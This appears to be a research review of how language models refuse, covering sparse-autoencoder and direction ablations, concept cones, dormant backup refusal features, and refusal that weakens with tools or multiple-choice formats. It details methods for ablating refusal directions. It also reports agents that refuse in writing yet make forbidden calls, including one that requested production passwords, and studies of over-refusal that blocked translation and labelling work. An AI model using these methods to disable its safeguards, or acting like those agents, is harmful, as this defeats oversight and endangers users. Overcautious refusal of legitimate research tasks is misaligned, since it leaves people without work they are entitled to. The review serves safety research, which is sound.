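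Removing two sets of features separately is more informative. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) did this in Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoder latents aligned with two kinds of refusal.

| Latents ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of self-reference prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned with harm refusals | 55% | 100% |
| Aligned with self-reference refusals | 95% | 35% |

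Each ablation left the other kind of refusal mostly intact, and ablating random latents had no effect. But these results come from a classifier that detects refusal phrases. According to a second judge, ablating the self-reference latents reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% and raised deflections from 35% to 50%, so only 10% of replies were neither. Much of the separation measured for those latents is therefore a change in wording, from formal refusal to deflection.

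### Shared latents with a specialised tail

If different directions are mixtures of the same features, sparse autoencoders should find many of the same latents behind them. Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents in each of three layers. Between 878 and 893 latents per layer appeared in all 11 lists. A smaller number appeared in only some lists, including latents for hate speech and for requests the model can't carry out.

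This overlap may exaggerate how much the kinds of refusal share. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any one token, so a list of 1,000 latents could include many that are equally inactive on refused and answered prompts. If the software breaks these ties in a fixed order, the same irrelevant latents will fill the remaining places in every list.

Steering offers a partial check, because it uses only the ten highest-ranked latents for each kind. In Gemma, these latents raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the original directions did. The results in Llama were less consistent. At the highest strength, its crime latents made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single control that turns refusal up or down.

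*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that some refusal features recur across seven categories of harm while others are specific to one. It suggests that the recurring features are closer to the core refusal mechanism. This is some independent evidence for a shared core with specialised additions, although the size of the core remains uncertain.

### Concept cones and independent directions

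The directions so far come from differences between sets of prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Adding more of a suitable direction had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful prompts while barely changing its replies to harmless ones.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone consists of every combination of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with non-negative weights:

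$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions increased.

A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose five perpendicular directions each have a component of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ along one refusal feature. Every direction in the cone between them has a component at least that large, so adding any of them raises the feature. If a harmful prompt activates the refusal feature at 3 and activates no other relevant features, ablating any one of the five directions lowers it to 2.4, which ends the refusal if the threshold for refusing is 2.5. With more dimensions, the directions at the edge of the cone lie further from the feature and have less effect, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

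Their stronger evidence comes from a stricter test. Because perpendicular directions can still disturb each other, they defined two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as *representationally independent* if ablating either leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer considered:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big).$$

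They penalised violations of this condition during the search and found several directions that controlled refusal and barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more produced more than ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such increase.

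This is good evidence that more than one internal signal contributes to refusal. It doesn't show that the model makes several separate decisions to refuse, since two independent signals could add up to one refusal score, and removing both would lower that score more than removing just one. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they say may limit how well the search captures distinct mechanisms. And because they used one mixed set of harmful requests to find the directions, the experiment can't show that different kinds of refusal, let alone different tasks, use different signals.

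More dimensions also seem to matter in larger models. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* computed directions for different topics, with cosines around 0.3, and found that ablating several of them removed refusal in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but ablating one did not. This could also happen with only one refusal feature. In the three-feature example, suppose a third kind of refusal has the same refusal feature of 3, plus a feature of its own. Ablating the crime direction leaves its refusal feature at 1.92, while ablating both the crime and incomplete-request directions lowers it to 1.41, which is below the threshold.

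### Features that stay dormant

Failed ablations are also hard to interpret because models can have backup mechanisms. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found redundant refusal features that interact non-linearly. Joad and colleagues describe these features as dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. Activating such features in Gemma first produced warnings, such as a claim that meditation is potentially harmful, and then, at higher strengths, refusals.

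Suppose a model refuses if either of two features exceeds 1.5. On harmful prompts, the main refusal feature $r$ is normally 3, and a backup feature has the value $\max(0,\,3-r)$, which is normally 0. Ablating the main feature sets $r$ to 0 and raises the backup to 3, so the model still refuses. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing. The model stops refusing only if both features are ablated.

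Backups would also fail the test for representational independence, because suppressing the main feature makes the backup more active. The test can therefore miss features that are physically separate but work together. If only some kinds of refusal had a backup, ablating a shared main feature would remove just the kinds without one, even though all kinds normally use the same mechanism.

### Telling one mechanism from several

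The most informative experiment would ablate the features common to two kinds of refusal, then the features specific to each, and measure both kinds after each ablation. If one mechanism produces both, removing the common features should end both. If removing specific features ends only their own kind of refusal, the two kinds may have separate mechanisms. But those features may instead be detectors that feed a shared refusal signal, as the bomb-making features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

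To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to measure the shared signal after removing the specific features. If the signal and the refusals both fall, the kinds of refusal differ in how the model detects a reason to refuse but share the steps that follow. If refusals stop while the signal stays high, the specific features affect refusal without going through the shared signal. If refusals persist, ablating several features together can reveal backup features. Steering is more useful at strengths that change only some replies, and directions should be compared at the strengths where they make the model refuse harmful requests at the same rate.

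None of these studies compares how models refuse harmful requests across tasks. Joad and colleagues vary the reason for refusing. Some of their prompts ask for translation or transcription, but the model declines those because it can't do them. The shared core they find makes a common refusal signal across tasks more plausible, but they don't test for one. Braun and colleagues come closer by varying the prompt format, but they test every direction on the same plain multiple-choice format.

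A low cosine between refusal directions from different tasks may also reflect different mixtures of features rather than different mechanisms. For example, a direction for incomplete requests contains a missing-information feature because the harmless prompts were complete. The translation feature cancels out of a direction computed from matched translation prompts, so a low cosine between that direction and one from chat would be harder to attribute to a different mixture, though harm might still contribute more to one direction than to the other. For chat and tool use, researchers have also compared the neurons involved, which comes closer to testing mechanism than comparing cosines does.

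## Whether recognised harm leads to refusal equally in chat, tool use and multiple choice

With a steepness of 2, the refusal curve from the first section gives a request with harm reading $h$ the refusal probability

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(h - t)}},$$

where $t$ is the refusal threshold. If the threshold is 1 in chat and 3 when the model has tools, a request with a reading of 2 has an 88% chance of refusal in chat and a 12% chance with tools. The model recognises the harm equally well in both cases.

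Refusal rates alone can't show that the threshold moved, because the probability of refusal depends only on the gap between $h$ and $t$. A lower harm reading could produce the same refusal rate as a higher threshold, and so could a mixture of the two. These explanations predict different results if a researcher restores a tool prompt's harm reading to its chat level.

| Account | Harm reading with tools | Threshold with tools | Refusal with tools | Refusal after restoring the reading to 2 |
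|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold | 2 | 3 | 12% | 12% |
| Weakened signal | 0 | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 2.5 | 12% | 27% |

The separate-decision view predicts a higher threshold, while the shared-mechanism view predicts a weaker signal. On the task-bound view, a harm direction found in chat might carry little information about tool prompts.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

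Behavioural studies found a gap between chat and tool use before anyone looked for its internal cause. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to handle bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transfer, with a ban on splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of scenarios of any one type. With a transfer tool, Llama attempted or made forbidden transfers in up to 85% of scenarios and Mistral in up to 76%. In one example, a model declined in chat to move $2,000 but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

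These were ordinary business tasks with a rule attached, so some of the failures may reflect poor rule-following more than a willingness to do harm. Llama broke the limit in 63% of even the plainest scenarios. The design also changes two things at once, as Rodríguez and colleagues point out, because a model with a tool both sees it and can act through it. Yu and colleagues had no condition that separated the two.

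In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked whether models refuse in writing and take a forbidden action in the same run. They gave six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, access to tools in settings such as pharmacy, law and finance, and scored the final text separately from the tool calls. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, models both refused in writing and made a forbidden call in 219 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call.

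To explain this, Cartagena and Teixeira propose that writing text and choosing tools are partly separate pathways, and that safety training mostly affects the first. They didn't examine the models' internals, and a single late refusal, rather than two conflicting decisions, could also explain the results. The tool calls come before the final text, so a model could fetch private records and only then decline to reveal them. The study also had no condition without tools, although both of the later studies of model internals describe it as a comparison between chat and tool versions of the same requests.

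A model's reluctance to use tools can easily be mistaken for safety. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24%.

Some of Claude's written reasoning suggests that it recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. A keyword classifier labelled the reasoning in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk before acting. In one of them, Claude identified a manipulation attempt, listed the security practices it should follow, and then requested four production passwords and keys, arguing that the tools had their own access controls. The classifier is crude, and written reasoning may not reflect what caused the tool call, so evidence that the decision to refuse is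 separate from recognising harm has to come from inside the model.

### From chat to tools in steps

Rodríguez and colleagues split the move from chat to tool use into steps. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, and presented each one in five conditions to eight open models:

1. In the chat condition, the model has no tools and should answer in prose.
2. An agent condition adds a system prompt about acting through tools, but provides none.
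3. In two exposure conditions, the model can see the tools but should still answer in prose. One keeps the system prompt's advice to issue tool calls, and the other removes it.
4. In the action condition, the model has the tools and an instruction to use them.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The exposure column uses the version that keeps the advice to issue calls. The last two columns compare the harm directions from the chat and action conditions and show how well the chat direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the action condition.

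| Model | Chat | Exposure | Action | Cosine of harm directions | AUROC of chat direction on tool prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 | 0.54 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 | 0.61 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 0.22 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 0.26 | 0.894 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 | 0.47 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 | 0.25 | 0.825 |
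| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 | 0.22 | 0.879 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 | 0.71 | 0.758 |

Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to action. The agent system prompt alone had little consistent effect. Showing the models the tools accounted for 35–88% of the total drop, or 23–62% in the version that didn't advise them to issue calls. So the models became less likely to refuse when they could see a suitable tool, even though the prompt still asked for prose.

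The exposure effect may be larger than these figures indicate. The team used a judge model to identify refusals in the two conditions without tools, but with tools they checked whether the model had called a function that the harmful task needed, so a harmful answer in prose didn't count as compliance. The result for Llama 3.1 8B, however, may exaggerate the drop. On AgentHarm's full set of harmful requests, the model refused 7.5% in a single exchange but ended 31.6% of longer agent runs with a refusal. The two rates were much closer for the other models.

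A smaller replication used 250 scenarios in which the model should not disclose someone's private information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of the improper requests in chat but only 0.4% with tools. Refusal rates for the two Gemma models dropped by 8 and 11 percentage points, and gpt-oss showed no significant change. The gap therefore also appears outside AgentHarm, but its size depends heavily on the model and the kind of harm.

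### What carries over between the two settings

A direction found in chat separates harmful from harmless requests when the model has tools, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. A direction found in tool use works about as well in chat, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.94. Using both directions together changed the AUROC on tool prompts by at most 0.02 compared with the better one alone. By this measure, chat and tool use share most of the readable information about harm.

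The directions from different settings are far from identical, with cosines of 0.22 to 0.71. Directions estimated from two halves of the data from one setting have cosines of at least 0.94, so noise doesn't explain the difference. In most models, the chat and tool directions are less similar in deeper layers. This is consistent with a shared recognition of harm in early layers that later layers process differently in each setting. But the estimates from early layers are too noisy to show how similar the directions are there.

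We can infer little about behaviour from a low cosine here. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both have a cosine of 0.22, but refusal fell by 84 points in Llama and 27 points in Gemma.

Rodríguez and colleagues also measured how much more each neuron in four late layers contributed to a shared harm direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The resulting neuron profiles correlated at only 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tool use. Profiles from two halves of the data within one setting correlated at 0.96 or more, except in gpt-oss, where the correlation was 0.72.

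To test whether these differences matter, the team picked the neurons that contributed most strongly in one setting relative to the other and replaced their activity with its average on harmless requests. In all seven models other than gpt-oss, with sets of 800 neurons or more, replacing a setting's own neurons changed its harm reading more than replacing the other setting's neurons or random neurons with similar total contributions. The same test on attention heads gave mixed results, and the other setting's heads often had the larger effect.

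This partly supports the task-bound view, because the models produce a similar harm reading from partly different neurons in chat and tool use. However, the experiment measured the harm reading and not refusal, so it doesn't show that those neurons control refusal separately in each setting.

### Refusal at the same harm reading

The central test compares refusal rates at equal harm readings. With tools, refusal rises almost in a step as the reading increases. In chat, the curve is nearly flat because the models refuse most harmful requests, including those with low readings. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate is 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The gap is smaller among the third with the highest readings, as we would expect if very harmful requests exceed the refusal thresholds for both chat and tool use.

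The tool threshold is higher than the chat threshold in every model. In five of the eight, the chat threshold lies below all of the harmful requests, so the data give only an upper limit for it. Chat refusal may still be sensitive to harm even though its curve is flat, because a logistic curve is flat far above its threshold. The opening formula could therefore produce a steep tool curve and a flat chat curve with the same slope parameter in both settings.

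Refusals with tools also gave way more readily than refusals in chat when the team tested them with text optimised to defeat refusal.

In chat, the models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's benign requests, even excluding refusals that cite only a lack of tools, as the team does for harmful requests. A low refusal threshold in chat could explain this, but so could the requests themselves, which describe actions that a model without tools can't perform. Gemma 4 12B mentioned a lack of ability or access in about 64% of its replies to benign requests. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may therefore come from a general tendency to decline actions the models can't carry out, whether or not those actions are harmful.

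### A weaker signal in four of five models

Gupta and colleagues reach a different conclusion with a similar design. Their 2,304 prompts present harmful and benign requests from finance, healthcare, education and law in three ways: as chat, with tools, and with tools plus a more pressing or manipulative framing. Simple rules check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health data. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when presented with tools but without the added framing.

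To look for a cause, the team computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and benign chat prompts at the decision token. They call this a refusal direction, but it is a harm direction because it was built by contrasting harmful and benign prompts. In four of the five models, the average projection onto this direction was significantly lower for tool prompts than for chat prompts. The team then set each tool prompt's projection to the value from the matching chat prompt and counted how many unsafe tool calls this prevented.

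| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on those requests | Signal weaker with tools | Unsafe calls reverted | Reverted by making no call | Chat refusal before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | Yes | 24% | 15% | 78% → 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | Yes | 20% | 13% | 49% → 33% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | Yes | 34% | 29% | 68% → 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | Yes | 90% | 87% | 66% → 100% |
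| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | No | 13% | 9% | 71% → 59% |

Command R7B has the lowest rate of unsafe calls largely because it seldom uses tools. It made calls on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Restoring the signal mostly stopped the models from calling a tool and rarely led to a safer call. Of the calls that remained, 80–96% were unsafe. Steering Mistral strongly along the direction cut unsafe calls from 27% to 1% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on benign requests from 51% to 5%. Weaker steering reduced unsafe calls to 17% and left benign tool use unchanged. The direction therefore somewhat influences whether Mistral acts, but it doesn't separate safe from unsafe actions well.

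The last column of the table gives reason to doubt what this direction measures. Removing a refusal signal should reduce refusal, but refusal went up in Qwen and Gemma. The Gemma figure is for the direction with the average activation removed, because ablating the original produced mostly broken text. Adding the direction at its natural strength made Qwen refuse 33% of benign chat requests and Llama 24%, but had almost no effect in Mistral and Gemma. In Command R7B, half of the outputs were unusable.

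The choice of layer probably contributed to these problems. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart, which tends to favour late layers because activations usually grow with depth. All five of their layers lie 81–84% of the way through the network, in the last fifth that Arditi and colleagues excluded. Only Command R7B's direction passed the check that ablating it barely changes predictions on harmless prompts. In Mistral and Gemma, no candidate layer passed.

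Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main comparison, but on 45–61% in the ablation, steering and patching experiments before any intervention. This difference is unexplained, and the corresponding figures for the other models are much closer together.

### Raised threshold or weakened signal

The two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Rodríguez and colleagues also found lower harm readings with tools, for 81–100% of the requests in each of their seven models other than gpt-oss. They give this little weight because tools shifted the activations along most directions. The shift along the harm direction was of ordinary size, between the 26th and 60th percentile of shifts along 400 random directions. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their drop with random directions, so it could also be part of a general shift in activations.

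The random directions show that tools cause a general movement rather than one specific to harm, but this movement could still reduce refusal. If later layers compare the raw harm reading with a fixed threshold, a fall from 2 to 1.5 makes refusal less likely, whatever happens along other directions.

The comparison at equal readings is better evidence for a higher refusal threshold with tools. Models refuse less often with tools than in chat even when the readings match, so lower readings can't explain the whole gap. This result doesn't depend on the choice of zero point either. Readings are lower on average with tools, so measuring each prompt from the average of its own setting would move the two thresholds further apart.

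Equal readings along one direction don't guarantee that a model recognises harm equally across tasks, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat and tool harm directions have a cosine of 0.22, so a common axis may miss much of the harm signal in either setting. Both studies also measure harm at the decision token in late layers, where harm and refusal directions largely coincide, so their harm measurements may already include part of the refusal decision.

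Llama 3.1 70B is the only model in both studies. Gupta and colleagues found no significant weakening of its signal, but the model made unsafe tool calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. These results fit a raised threshold better than a weakened signal.

The patching results suggest that tools may both weaken the harm signal and raise the threshold for refusal. In the opening example, restoring the reading would turn about 86% of compliant replies into refusals if tools only weakened the signal, about 17% if they did both, and none if they only raised the threshold. In four of the models, patching reversed 13–34% of replies, close to the prediction for both effects. Gemma's 90% fits a weakened signal alone, but almost all of those reversals were missing calls, and ablating its direction had the wrong effect. The lower rates in the other models are also ambiguous, because patching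 restored only one direction at one layer and may have left out much of the signal that tools had weakened.

Replies to harmless requests offer another way to separate the accounts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), by a different Gupta, uses signal detection theory, a method for telling poor discrimination from a shift in willingness to respond. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, then discriminability and the criterion are

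$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A higher $c$ means it has a weaker tendency to refuse either kind.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was higher with the latter in every model. Effects on discriminability ($d'$) were smaller and less consistent. With $d'$ fixed at 2.35, raising the criterion from 0.302 to 0.553 would lower refusal of unsafe requests from 81% to 73% and refusal of safe ones from 7% to 4%. Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open models.

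These results show that context can change how readily a model refuses (its criterion) without much changing how well it tells safe from unsafe (its sensitivity). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found that training can have the same effect on decisions to act. When four models learned to imitate steered copies of themselves, their criterion shifted with no significant change in sensitivity.

If tool use weakens the harm signal, so that harmful requests look more like harmless ones, $d'$ should fall. If it raises the threshold for refusal, $d'$ should stay the same and models should refuse fewer requests of both kinds. The method can't distinguish a raised threshold from an equal drop in the harm signal for every request, because both leave the two groups equally far apart. The prompts from Gupta and colleagues are poorly suited to this test because the models refused at most 1% of the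 harmless ones in chat, which left almost no room for a decrease. AgentHarm is a better choice because models refuse many of its harmless requests in chat.

### Competition with the tool call

A threshold describes when a model refuses but not what makes the threshold rise. One possibility is that refusal competes with a tendency to call tools. Suppose having tools adds a pull $u$ towards making a call, and the model refuses when the harm reading is high enough to overcome it:

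$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(h - 1 - u)}}.$$

With $u=0$ in chat and $u=2$ with tools, the threshold is 1 in chat and 3 with tools, as in the opening example, although harm recognition and the refusal mechanism are the same in both.

There is good evidence that Qwen3 8B has an internal pull towards calling tools. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. The model calls a tool when asked to write a function but replies in text when asked to discuss one. They averaged the difference in layer 24 activations at the last prompt position to get a tool-call vector. Adding the vector made the model call tools in other domains, such as web search and email, and subtracting it stopped the calls. In long customer-service tasks, adding it produced calls on 70% of the turns where the model would have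 written text, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls.

Much of this pull toward calling a tool comes from the text around the request. When tool descriptions and formatting rules surrounded a neutral coding request, Qwen opened with a tool call 85% of the time. The formatting rules alone raised the probability to nearly 1. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that indicate no tool is needed, and these features suppress the call. The model therefore calls a tool by default on such tasks unless other signals override it.

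Competition would explain why the mere presence of tools reduces refusal. It is also consistent with the patching results, since a direction that opposes tool calls in general would stop unsafe calls without making the remaining ones safer, and if strong enough, it would stop benign calls too.

Gong and colleagues used ordinary tasks, so the link to harmful requests is still an inference. One could test it by subtracting the tool-call vector while the model processes a harmful request with tools available. If the model then refuses about as often as it does in chat, its tendency to call tools had raised the threshold for refusal. If it gives a harmful answer in prose, something else had weakened refusal.

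### What a multiple-choice score measures

In multiple-choice questions, another response also competes with refusal. This matters because researchers and developers use such questions to assess dangerous capabilities. WMDP, a common test, has 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues compared the standard multiple-choice version with open questions on the same content.

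The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those they usually refused when asked in open form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures whether a model knows the answer, but gives almost no information about whether it would provide that answer to someone who asked directly, which developers have to test with open questions.

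Epifantsev and colleagues computed a refusal direction in Llama from refused and answered prompts in another dataset, then measured the cosine between that direction and the activation on each question. At layer 11, the cosine was 0.11 to 0.12 for open WMDP questions that the model usually refused. It was about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Typical harmful prompts had a cosine of about 0.34, so the signal was fairly weak even for the refused WMDP questions.

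The ratio of about three between open and multiple-choice questions is hard to interpret by itself. The cosines measure positions rather than differences, so anything that multiple-choice prompts share can change them. Harmless multiple-choice questions would be a fair baseline. If those had a cosine of −0.05, the hazardous ones would differ from them about as much as hazardous open questions differ from harmless prompts.

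A comparison within each format is more convincing. Among open questions, those that Llama refused more often had higher cosines. In multiple-choice form, the same groups of questions had nearly equal cosines, so the signal that distinguished them had mostly disappeared. Qwen's results are weak evidence either way, because all its cosines were close to zero and only 67 questions had led to any refusal.

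The team attributes the loss of refusal to competition from the answer letter. They estimated the likely next word at each layer and found that the correct letter became likely quite suddenly, in layers 15 to 18 of Llama. On open questions, the first word of a refusal became likely gradually, from about layer 11. The causal evidence is the earlier result that ablating the heads that favour answer letters makes a refusal slightly more likely in Llama, but not in Qwen.

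Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, before the answer letter becomes likely and well before the heads in question (layers 24 to 31). Those heads may help keep a refusal out of the output, but they can't have weakened the signal at layer 11.

Something earlier must have caused that, possibly weaker recognition of harm. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure a harm direction, so Llama may have recognised the hazard without refusing, or it may have represented an exam question as less harmful than a direct one. One could test this by taking a harm direction from open questions and measuring how far it separates hazardous from harmless multiple-choice questions. If the gap is as large as it is for open questions, the model still recognises harm in the new format, and refusal is lost at a later step. If the gap is smaller, the format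 has weakened recognition too.

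## Whether a harmless task on harmful text should be refused

Llama 3.1 8B almost never refuses hazardous multiple-choice questions, but this is a fault only if answering with a letter calls for as much caution as explaining the answer. The same issue arises for translation, summarization and classification. If these tasks deserve different responses, a model that refused equally often in all of them would be wrong in some.

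### The task or the output

On one view, a model should judge a request by its task. Moderators need to classify threats, courts to translate them and researchers to sort them into datasets, and none of these people wants help carrying out a threat. Maskey and colleagues take this view of translation and sentiment analysis. For example, they count refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home as over-refusal.

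Refusals of this kind have interfered with safety research. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes a Korean benchmark for finding dangerous posts about suicide, which the researchers translated into English with GPT-4. Of the 111 illegal or harmful posts they checked, GPT-4 refused to translate two and returned unrelated text instead. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 800 replies to harmful requests as refused, complied or unclear. Claude declined to label 34 of them, so the researchers did it by hand. They found 14 refusals, 17 unclear replies and only three that gave harmful help. The study attributes the missing labels to Claude's "safety layer", so a separate filter, rather than the model itself, may have blocked them.

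Classification of harmful text is easy to decide because the output is only a label. The dispute is mainly about tasks such as translation, where the harmful text reappears in the output.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, judge such tasks by their output. They argue that a responsible person would stop a harmless task on discovering that the material was dangerous, and that a model should too. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as a text on weapon production. They also cite the case of Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly by translating radical books and videos into English.

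The comparison with human translators is imperfect. Mehanna's offence was supporting an organisation, and a court interpreter could translate the same videos for the prosecution without committing that offence. Human translators also usually know something about their client, while a model often has only the text and a one-line instruction.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies a similar standard when labeling replies. A story that contains the harmful specifics counts as compliance, because the fictional framing doesn't change what the user receives. An on-topic reply without usable details counts as a refusal.

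Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the texts. Many of Maskey and colleagues' harmful texts are questions or instructions, and translating a question about chlorine gas doesn't tell anyone how to make it. Chu and colleagues' texts are answers to harmful questions, averaging about 311 tokens, so translating them can give new readers usable advice. One could consistently want a model to translate the question but not the answer. The two teams also agree to some extent about rewriting. Maskey and colleagues leave rephrasing out of their benign tasks because a request to make a call for violence more persuasive is itself harmful.

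### How the label changes the direction

The choice of label affects what researchers find inside a model because it determines which prompts they average. Suppose a model refuses to translate a harmful text. A researcher who judges by the task puts that prompt among the over-refusals, while one who judges by the output puts it among the harmful-refusals. If the model translates the text, the first researcher includes the prompt in the baseline as a benign request that the model answered, while the second excludes it as a harmful request.

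Suppose a residual stream has one coordinate for harmful content and one for refusal, and that refused prompts with harmful text average $(4,3)$, harmful texts that the model translates average $(4,0)$, and harmless prompts average $(0,0)$. If prompts are judged by their task, the translated harmful texts count as benign, and if they make up half of the benign prompts that the model answers, the baseline is $(2,0)$. The last column compares the reading for harmful texts that the model translates with the reading for refused prompts.

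| How the researcher builds the contrast | Baseline | Direction found | Relative reading for harmful texts translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by the task | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 47% |
| Judging by the output | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | 64% |
| Refused against translated, both with harmful text | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | 0% |

All three researchers might call the result a refusal direction. Judging by the output adds the largest amount of harmful content to it, and comparing only prompts with harmful text removes that content entirely. The same translations in the same model would then seem to carry about two-thirds, half or none of the refusal signal, depending on the method.

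How a refusal is labelled can also determine whether there is an over-refusal direction to study. If refusals are judged by the output, refusing to translate a dangerous answer is correct, so these refusals can't be used as examples of over-refusal. The claim that over-refusal has a different geometry in each task therefore depends partly on which refusals were first judged to be mistakes.

### Harmful text in nine harmless tasks

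Chu and colleagues tested how models treat harmful text in ordinary tasks. They had a model without safety restrictions write harmful questions in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and answer them. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. The team combined each flagged answer with each of nine tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models, collecting 12,213 responses per model. They then used the same classifier to check whether each response was harmful.

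The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, both averaged over the nine models and for Qwen3, the open model with the highest average.

| Task | All nine models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into Traditional Chinese | 51.2 | 95.6 |
| Summarise | 40.0 | 74.0 |
| Explain with examples | 35.2 | 77.2 |
| Write a story based on the text | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Polish | 31.9 | 41.6 |
| Extend | 26.8 | 43.3 |
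| Suggest how to spread the ideas | 14.5 | 20.1 |
| Write posts about a fictional ethnic group in the same style | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Write posts about the group on the same topic | 7.1 | 0.4 |

Averaged over all tasks, two of the newest models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, gave harmful responses 38.9% and 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3 8B. In translation, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 61.4%. Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't necessarily safer. Someone who judges by whether the task is harmless could see the increase from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 as progress against over-refusal. Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal doesn't occur in their data, because the texts are severe violations, but that claim depends on judging by the output rather than the task.

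The team calls all nine tasks harmless because it assesses each one without the supplied text. That makes sense for translation but less so for the last three tasks in the table. Asking for advice on spreading hate speech, or for posts about an ethnic group in the style of a hateful text, is harmful whether or not the supplied text is considered. These tasks have the lowest rates, so the differences in how the models treat the tasks are partly sensible.

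However, the table is better evidence of what the models produced than of how often they refused, because a model can have a low rate without refusing. A friendly post about the fictional group would count as harmless, as would a neutral summary of a violent text, whereas a faithful translation reproduces whatever made the original harmful. The classifier also agreed with human annotators on only 81% of a sample of 600 responses, and its accuracy may differ between Chinese translations and English text.

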